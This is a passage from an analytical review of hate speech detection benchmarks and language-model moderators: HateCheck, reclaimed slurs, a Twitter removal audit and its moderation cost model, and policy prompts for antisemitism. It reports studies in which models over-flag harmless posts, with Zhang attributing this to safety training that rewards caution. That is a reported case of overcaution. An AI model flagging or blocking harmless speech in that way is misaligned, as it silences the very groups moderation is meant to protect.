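*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes a test suite for reclaimed slurs, with 109 templates in which people use anti-LGBTQ slurs without hostility. Gender-queer annotators rated how harmful each text would be depending on who had written it. HateCheck doesn't account for the speaker, who can change the right answer for a sentence.

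Five language models tended to flag the harmless texts. All of them did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the insulted group, though those signs should have counted as evidence that the texts were harmless. The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step about the identity of each text's author.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report that current moderation tools still largely fail to tell reclaimed slurs from hateful ones, and so suppress the speech of the groups they should protect. A detector that found more implicit hate by flagging more of everything would make this suppression worse.

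### Language models and counter-speech

GPT-3.5 was a great improvement on the four systems that Röttger and colleagues had tested. It got 99.7% of the hateful English sentences right and 78.6% of the harmless ones. (Das and colleagues call these figures F1 scores, but they match the share of correct answers across the tests. On the usual definition, the macro F1 would be about 91 out of 100.)

Its remaining errors were concentrated in a few places:

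| Test | GPT-3.5, % right |
|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | 99.3 |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | 73.3 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 75.3 |
| Negated hate, harmless | 91.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 41.0 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 59.6 |

Counter-speech made up almost two thirds of GPT-3.5's roughly 250 false alarms. In Arabic, the model recognised only 1.4% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. Unlike the older systems, GPT-3.5 could evidently follow a negation, but it often failed to distinguish a writer's own view from one the writer was quoting. Kruk and colleagues found that GPT-4 made the same mistake when sorting dogwhistles.

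GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a high score on these suites is weaker evidence that a model detects hate speech well than it was in 2021. Becker and colleagues summarise recent work in which prompted multilingual language models did better than older classifiers on some functional tests but often did worse on real posts than smaller models trained for the task. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so its sentences and labels may be in the training data of newer language models. A near-perfect score from a 2026 model could partly reflect memorisation.

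Becker and colleagues ran a different kind of test on GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, comparing its labels with people's on several thousand texts that language models had written about various groups. The model found 91.8% of the hateful texts, with a precision of 81.7%. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful ones harmless. Its F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about Asian people. These texts aren't sorted by type of hate, so the figures don't measure how well GPT-5-mini handles insinuation. But this much newer model still raised too many false alarms and treated groups unequally, as earlier models did on HateCheck.

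### Testing hate that sounds like an argument

SoftHateBench, a newer benchmark that Becker and colleagues also describe, comes closer to testing implicit hate as people write it. Its texts use arguments to express hostility toward a group while technically complying with a platform's rules. Many systems that detect open hate fail on them. The remark about hiring standards expresses this kind of hostility, which HateCheck doesn't test.

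A benchmark of this sort has to deal with a problem that HateCheck avoided, which is that the same words can argue against a policy with or without hostility to the people it helps. If the benchmark had no harmless arguments on the same subjects, a detector could score well by flagging anyone who opposes immigration. Harmless counterparts were HateCheck's best idea, and they are even more necessary here than they were for slurs.

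For implicit hate, the counterpart would often need to keep the same words and change the context. With the remark about the sheds, one test case could say that the family came from abroad, and the other that they came from two streets away. A detector that gave both the same answer would get one of them wrong. Mendelsohn and colleagues' experiment with dogwhistles in HateCheck's templates changed the words and kept the context, so it could not show whether any system used the context.

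Annotators would disagree about many such pairs. Instead of a single right answer, a suite could record the share of people who found each version hateful, then check whether a detector's score moves in the same direction as that share when the context changes. This would lose the clear pass-or-fail result that makes HateCheck easy to use, but it would allow jokes and insinuations back into the test.

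## Judging by written rules: language models as moderators

HateCheck's sentences stand alone, but a moderator who uses a language model can put the platform's rules, the post, the earlier messages in the thread and a note about the writer in the prompt. For the remark about the sheds, the moderator could add that the family had come from abroad. Most tests of policy prompts have given the model only the rules and one post to judge.

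### From a written rule to a verdict

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a prompt of this kind. The prompt defines hate speech as language that promotes violence against people, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of characteristics such as race, religion, caste or disability. One of the five common forms it lists, animosity, includes "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group". It excludes posts that are merely offensive, political or profane. It ends with an instruction to return a single number, 1 for hate or 0 for anything else, and the post to be judged.

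Software turns such a prompt into a decision in four steps:

1. It joins the rules and the post into one text.
2. The model computes vectors for that text using attention, so the words of the rules can affect how it represents the words of the post.
3. The model gives a score to every word or symbol that could come next, including "1" and "0".
4. The program converts the scores into probabilities and picks an answer.

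If only two answers matter, the probability of "1" is:

p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀))

With invented scores of 2.0 for "1" and 0.5 for "0", p is 0.82. Some moderation models return this probability, so the platform can choose a threshold, while others return only the answer. Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at a temperature of 1, at which the model's answer is drawn at random according to the probabilities. A post with a p of 0.82 would then get "0" nearly one time in five.

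A trained classifier learns a platform's rules from labeled posts, so if the platform decides to protect caste, its engineers have to find and label posts about caste and retrain the classifier. If a language model moderates from a written policy in its prompt, they can add one word to the policy. But the model also learned a good deal about hate speech from its training text, and a written rule doesn't necessarily override that.

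The wording of the prompt also affects what counts as an error. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators followed Twitter's policy, which covered incitement to violence and direct attacks on protected groups, but the prompt asks for implicit negativity too. GPT-5.1 may therefore have been marked wrong on some tweets for following its instructions.

### What Twitter had removed

The tweets date from September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. For each of eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a preference for those that had likes and replies. They did the same for each of four countries where most tweets are in English. The three annotators agreed moderately (kappa 0.50).

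Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. The last column of this table shows how many of the hateful ones had gone, and the middle column, explained below, rates the best trained detector:

| | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision of best detector | Hateful tweets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 22.4% |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 25.9% |
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 19.9% |
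| German | 74 | 0.12 | 16.2% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 24.3% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 9.4% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 17.5% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 23.2% |

Across the eight languages, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. Of all the hateful tweets, 8.6% were gone because Twitter had suspended the author's account, and 11.8% had been deleted by either Twitter or the author, but the data don't show which. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets. This range is an estimate of recall, which can't be calculated from Meta's published precision of about 91%.

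Neutral tweets disappear too, for example when users delete them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between accounts, hateful tweets in the eight languages were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult material 17 points more likely. But in the four English-speaking countries, hateful tweets were about six points more likely to disappear than neutral ones.

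Twitter doesn't appear to have caught obvious hate more often than subtle hate. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared no more often (20.4%) than those that only one of them had (21.3%). Some of the tweets still online openly called for killing people, so the difficulty of detecting implicit hate can't explain why they stayed up.

### Ranking tweets by how hateful they seem

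Average precision measures how well a detector ranks posts. The program sorts the posts by score, calculates the share of posts down to each hateful one that are hateful, and averages those shares. If a list has three hateful posts, at positions 1, 4 and 10, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.60. A random order would score about the same as the proportion of hateful posts, which is 0.002 for the English tweets.

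The best detector scored 0.11 for English, more than fifty times better than a random order, but a reviewer working down the list would still find, on average, about eight harmless tweets for each hateful one. The Turkish score of 0.02 is only about four times better than random. Perspective API was the best trained detector in all eight languages, even though it doesn't officially support Turkish.

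GPT-5.1 gave each tweet only a 1 or a 0, so the researchers could not use it to rank tweets. They measured its precision and recall instead, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. Hateful tweets are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms greatly reduces precision.

In the earlier HateDay study, Tonneau and colleagues compared detectors on three kinds of text: existing research datasets, HateCheck's sentences and random tweets. They tested Perspective and two small language models with prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B. The table shows average precision out of 100:

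| | Research datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B, English | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |
| Perspective, French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 33.5 | 84.9 | 7.3 |
| Aya 23 8B, French | 37.1 | 84.0 | 5.3 |

Average precision drops as hateful posts become rarer, and more than two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, which explains part of the fall from left to right. But rarity doesn't explain why Perspective did so much better in French than in English.

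Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better when research datasets concentrated on the same groups that people attacked in real tweets. The match was poor for political hate, which made up as much as 66% of the hateful German tweets. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but the 2026 audit used Twitter's narrower policy, under which party supporters are not a protected group.

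The false alarms were much like those of older filters. In the 2026 audit, ordinary abuse and swearing made up 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores (the top 0.5%). Others quoted hate speech to discuss it. HateDay also mentions a reply that read only "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". It could well be hateful, but the annotators saw none of the surrounding conversation and could not be sure. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be implicit hate that was sampled without its context.

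Neither study labelled its hateful tweets as explicit or implicit, so recall for implicit hate on a live platform is still unknown. HateDay offers a hint, since tweets that its annotators had disagreed about were more common among the hateful tweets that the best detectors ranked low.

### How many people it would take

A detector that ranks badly can still save people time. In the 2026 audit, half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and people review them from the top. The number that people can review in a day is:

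N = M × r × h / k

M is the number of moderators, r is the number of tweets each reviews in an hour, h is the number of hours in a working day, and k is the number of people who check each tweet. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, 8 hours and 3 people per tweet, which works out to about 267 tweets a day per moderator.

The simulated platform needed 26,654 moderators, who could review 7.1 million tweets a day, to find 80% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages. The researchers estimated that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages, so moderators would review roughly 40 tweets for each of the 180,000 hateful ones they found. Three people would review each tweet. The moderators' wages would equal 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

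Two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or retweets in their first ten minutes, while 11% of hateful tweets attracted 80% of all the engagement. A platform could therefore spend less by reviewing popular tweets first. This could prevent 80% of the engagement with hate for 7.9% of revenue, or 2.6% if one person checked each tweet instead of three. For English alone, the cost would be 1.3%.

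The maximum fines for failing to deal with illegal content are 6% of global revenue in the European Union and 10% in Britain, so the audit's conclusion that better moderation is affordable holds only for some languages and assumptions. The main estimate also differs between versions of the paper, at 2.9% in one and 7.9% in another.

Even the cheaper goal is a poor fit for implicit hate. The simulation ranks each tweet by its hate score multiplied by the logarithm of its engagement:

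S = score × log(1 + engagement)

Suppose an open insult has a score of 0.9 and 10 likes, and an insinuation has a score of 0.1 and 1,000 likes. With natural logarithms, the insult gets 2.16 and the insinuation 0.69. A million likes would raise the insinuation only to 1.38. People would review the insult first, although the insinuation had a hundred times as many likes.

A language model placed after the ranking would have the same blind spot. Kath and colleagues explain that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to save these models for difficult cases such as sarcasm. But a smaller program has to pick out those cases, and it will pass over an insinuation it scores as harmless.

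### The end of Perspective API

Perspective, which did the ranking in this simulation, shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

Researchers who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective describe problems caused by their field's dependence on the service. Some papers drew conclusions that toxicity scores could not support. Results changed when Google retrained the model without telling its users. Researchers could measure unequal treatment of different groups but could not find out what caused it. Developers of language models used Perspective to label training data, filter it and then grade the finished models, so a model could score well by reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

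The researchers argue that a field should build and govern its own measuring tools, and list ten requirements for such tools. They also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that others can keep studying the service after it closes.

A platform that writes its own rules in a policy prompt still depends on another company if that company owns the model, because the company can change or withdraw it. A platform that runs an open model on its own computers can at least keep the same version and rerun old posts to see whether a change to the rules altered the model's decisions.

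### Models that flag too much

GPT-5.1's low precision fits an older pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) cites Zhang and others (2024, not the BiasX team) as evidence that language models can be oversensitive to implicit hate. The models can also be poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence doesn't match how often they are right, so a platform can't fix the problem by acting only on their confident verdicts.

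Experiments by Zhang (2025), described by Kath and colleagues, suggest that a model's tendency to flag too much or too little comes from its training. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat labeled too many texts abusive, which Zhang attributed to safety training that rewards caution. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were trained to follow instructions but had no such safety training, labeled too few texts abusive. These patterns held across several datasets and prompts. If Zhang is right, prompting alone may not correct these errors.

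Those four models are old, but newer ones have the same fault. Patel and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 models, from 2025, caught most antisemitic posts but wrongly flagged many others. GPT-5-mini, also from 2025, labeled 748 harmless texts hateful in the test by Becker and colleagues described earlier. GPT-5.1 is the newest model in any of these studies, and more capable models have appeared since. These may well recognize insinuation better, but to be useful on a live feed, they would also have to leave nearly all harmless posts alone.

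Patel and colleagues cite Fasching and Lelkes (2025) for the finding that moderation systems built on different language models give inconsistent judgments. Two platforms with identical rules could therefore treat the same joke differently if they used different models.

### A written definition of antisemitism

To test whether written rules help, Patel and colleagues used the definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, and its list of examples. They tested eight open models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma 3 (12B and 27B), Mistral (8B and 24B), QwQ 32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The test set was 11,315 tweets. People applying the same definition had labeled 17% of them antisemitic.

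Adding only the short definition to a simple prompt left most models no better or slightly worse, though QwQ 32B's F1 rose by 0.03. Adding the examples as well helped most models, but not Llama 8B or Mistral 24B. In repeated runs, the longer policy again did not consistently improve results.

Instructions on how to read a post worked better. Patel and colleagues wrote a prompt that takes the model through five steps:

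1. Break the post down to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
5. Judge whether the author's attitude to Jewish people is favourable.

This prompt improved every model's score. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.66, 0.09 higher than with the simpler prompts. The researchers then removed one step at a time and found that the steps about sarcasm, the author's purpose and the author's attitude mattered most. Most models may have done better without the fourth step, which tells them to apply the definition.

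That result makes sense for implicit hate. Someone who reads that "bankers" are ruining the country usually has more trouble working out whom the writer means and what the writer thinks of them than defining antisemitism. The second, third and fifth steps cover those questions. But the models still made some of the same errors as a word list. They flagged quotations, news reports and neutral opinions because they contained offensive terms or stereotypes. They also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that formed a slur, and a personal name that resembles one.

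Reaching the score of 0.66 also took a lot of computing, because the program asked the model for 30 answers to each post and used the majority answer. At that rate, checking the roughly 100 million original tweets posted each day in the audit's eight languages would take about three billion answers a day.

The choice of policy is contentious too. One of the IHRA's examples of antisemitism is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. Critics say this example restricts free speech, and some people consider the claim political, not antisemitic. Under this prompt, a model that flagged a tweet making the claim would be following the policy correctly. A policy prompt can't settle the argument, but if the platform publishes it, users and campaigners can read the disputed sentence.

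In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) avoided the dispute by using mainly kinds of incident that count as antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and a rival one, the Jerusalem Declaration. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on short reports of incidents, such as vandalism or a speech, rather than on posts. The models had to identify the type of antisemitism each report described.

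In this test, definitions helped most with verbal incidents, such as someone repeating an old antisemitic trope. Labelled examples helped more with physical acts such as assault. GPT-4o failed to identify one incident as antisemitic from its description alone, but succeeded after the researchers added definitions of each type of harm.

The two results are compatible. Halevy and colleagues defined each narrow type, which gives a model something specific to look for, while the IHRA text covers everything at once. A report written for a monitoring group also explains what happened, but the reader of a tweet has to work that out. The models still had trouble with historical context and antisemitic symbols, which are also common in implicit hate.

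### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Slurs would seem to be the easy part of hate speech detection, but a reclaimed slur requires the same kind of inference as an insinuation, because its meaning depends on who is speaking and why. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, reported how eight systems handled 300 posts, a hundred for each of three slurs: one against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. They paired four general language models with moderation models from the same developers:

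| Developer | General model | Moderation model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma 9B |
| Allen Institute for AI | WildLlama 7B | WildGuard |

At least five members of the insulted group judged each post. They were asked to assume that the writer also belonged to the group, and on that basis they considered about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

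No system reliably agreed with these judgments. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where a value below zero means less agreement than expected by chance. The systems did best on the slur against women and worst on the one against Black people, for which only Llama 3.1 had a kappa above zero, at 0.04. A program that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after the researchers had added definitions to their prompts.

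WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. This is partly a problem with the test, because WildGuard's developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, and it cannot output "reclaimed" as a label. A platform that used it to moderate posts would still silence all those writers.

Llama Guard 3 does not always follow its own written policy, which defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. A Black writer who greets a friend with a reclaimed slur does neither, so the post does not break the rule. Yet Llama Guard 3 flagged many reclaimed uses, nearly always under that rule.

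Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the six systems that could accept them. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The written explanations changed more than the decisions. Without the definitions, explanations of why a use was reclaimed differed from slur to slur and mentioned details such as playfulness or affection. With them, the most typical words for every slur were words from the definitions, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride".

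The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most typical word in explanations of why a use of the anti-Black slur was *derogatory*. The models apparently adopted the rule's vocabulary without getting much better at applying it. A moderator reading such an explanation could easily mistake it for evidence that the model had considered the rule.

ShieldGemma's results show how F1 can exaggerate an improvement. When the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient in general rather than better at telling the two apart. That is slightly overstated, since the drop was about twice as large for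 reclaimed uses, but the new sentence also made the model more likely to let real abuse through.

All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might do better. But a post on its own often doesn't reveal who wrote it, and neither a newer model nor a better definition can fix that. The annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group. A platform would have to find out, perhaps from the writer's profile or earlier posts, and that raises privacy questions that a policy prompt can't resolve.

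### Asking several viewpoints

In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) have several agents discuss a post instead of giving one model a longer rule. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to play one role. A moderator agent consults community agents, each of which represents a demographic group and draws on publicly available information about it. For example, the moderator might consult an agent representing Muslims about a post on a mosque.

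They scored the system by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of hateful posts caught + share of harmless posts left alone)

A program that flags everything scores 0.5 on this measure, however many of the posts are hateful, so a system can't do well by over-flagging. On ToxiGen, the set of machine-written sentences about minority groups, the agents beat several ways of prompting a model directly, including giving it examples and asking it to reason step by step. Accuracy improved for all the target groups.

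The design suits implicit hate because recognizing it often takes knowledge that members of the targeted group have and typical readers lack. Perspective learned from the reactions of ordinary readers, so it missed many coded attacks. But ToxiGen is a weak test of the design, since its sentences are easier to classify than real tweets and many of its labels are doubtful. Each extra agent also makes a post more expensive to judge.

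A community agent is still a language model describing a community from published sources. When Chance and Chang asked models to explain reclaimed uses of the anti-Black slur, the models referred to "communities" in general and seldom named Black people until the prompt mentioned group membership. An agent built on such a model could give a confident but wrong account of what Black users find offensive. Chance and Chang's 300 posts would be a good test of community agents, because members of each community have already labelled them.
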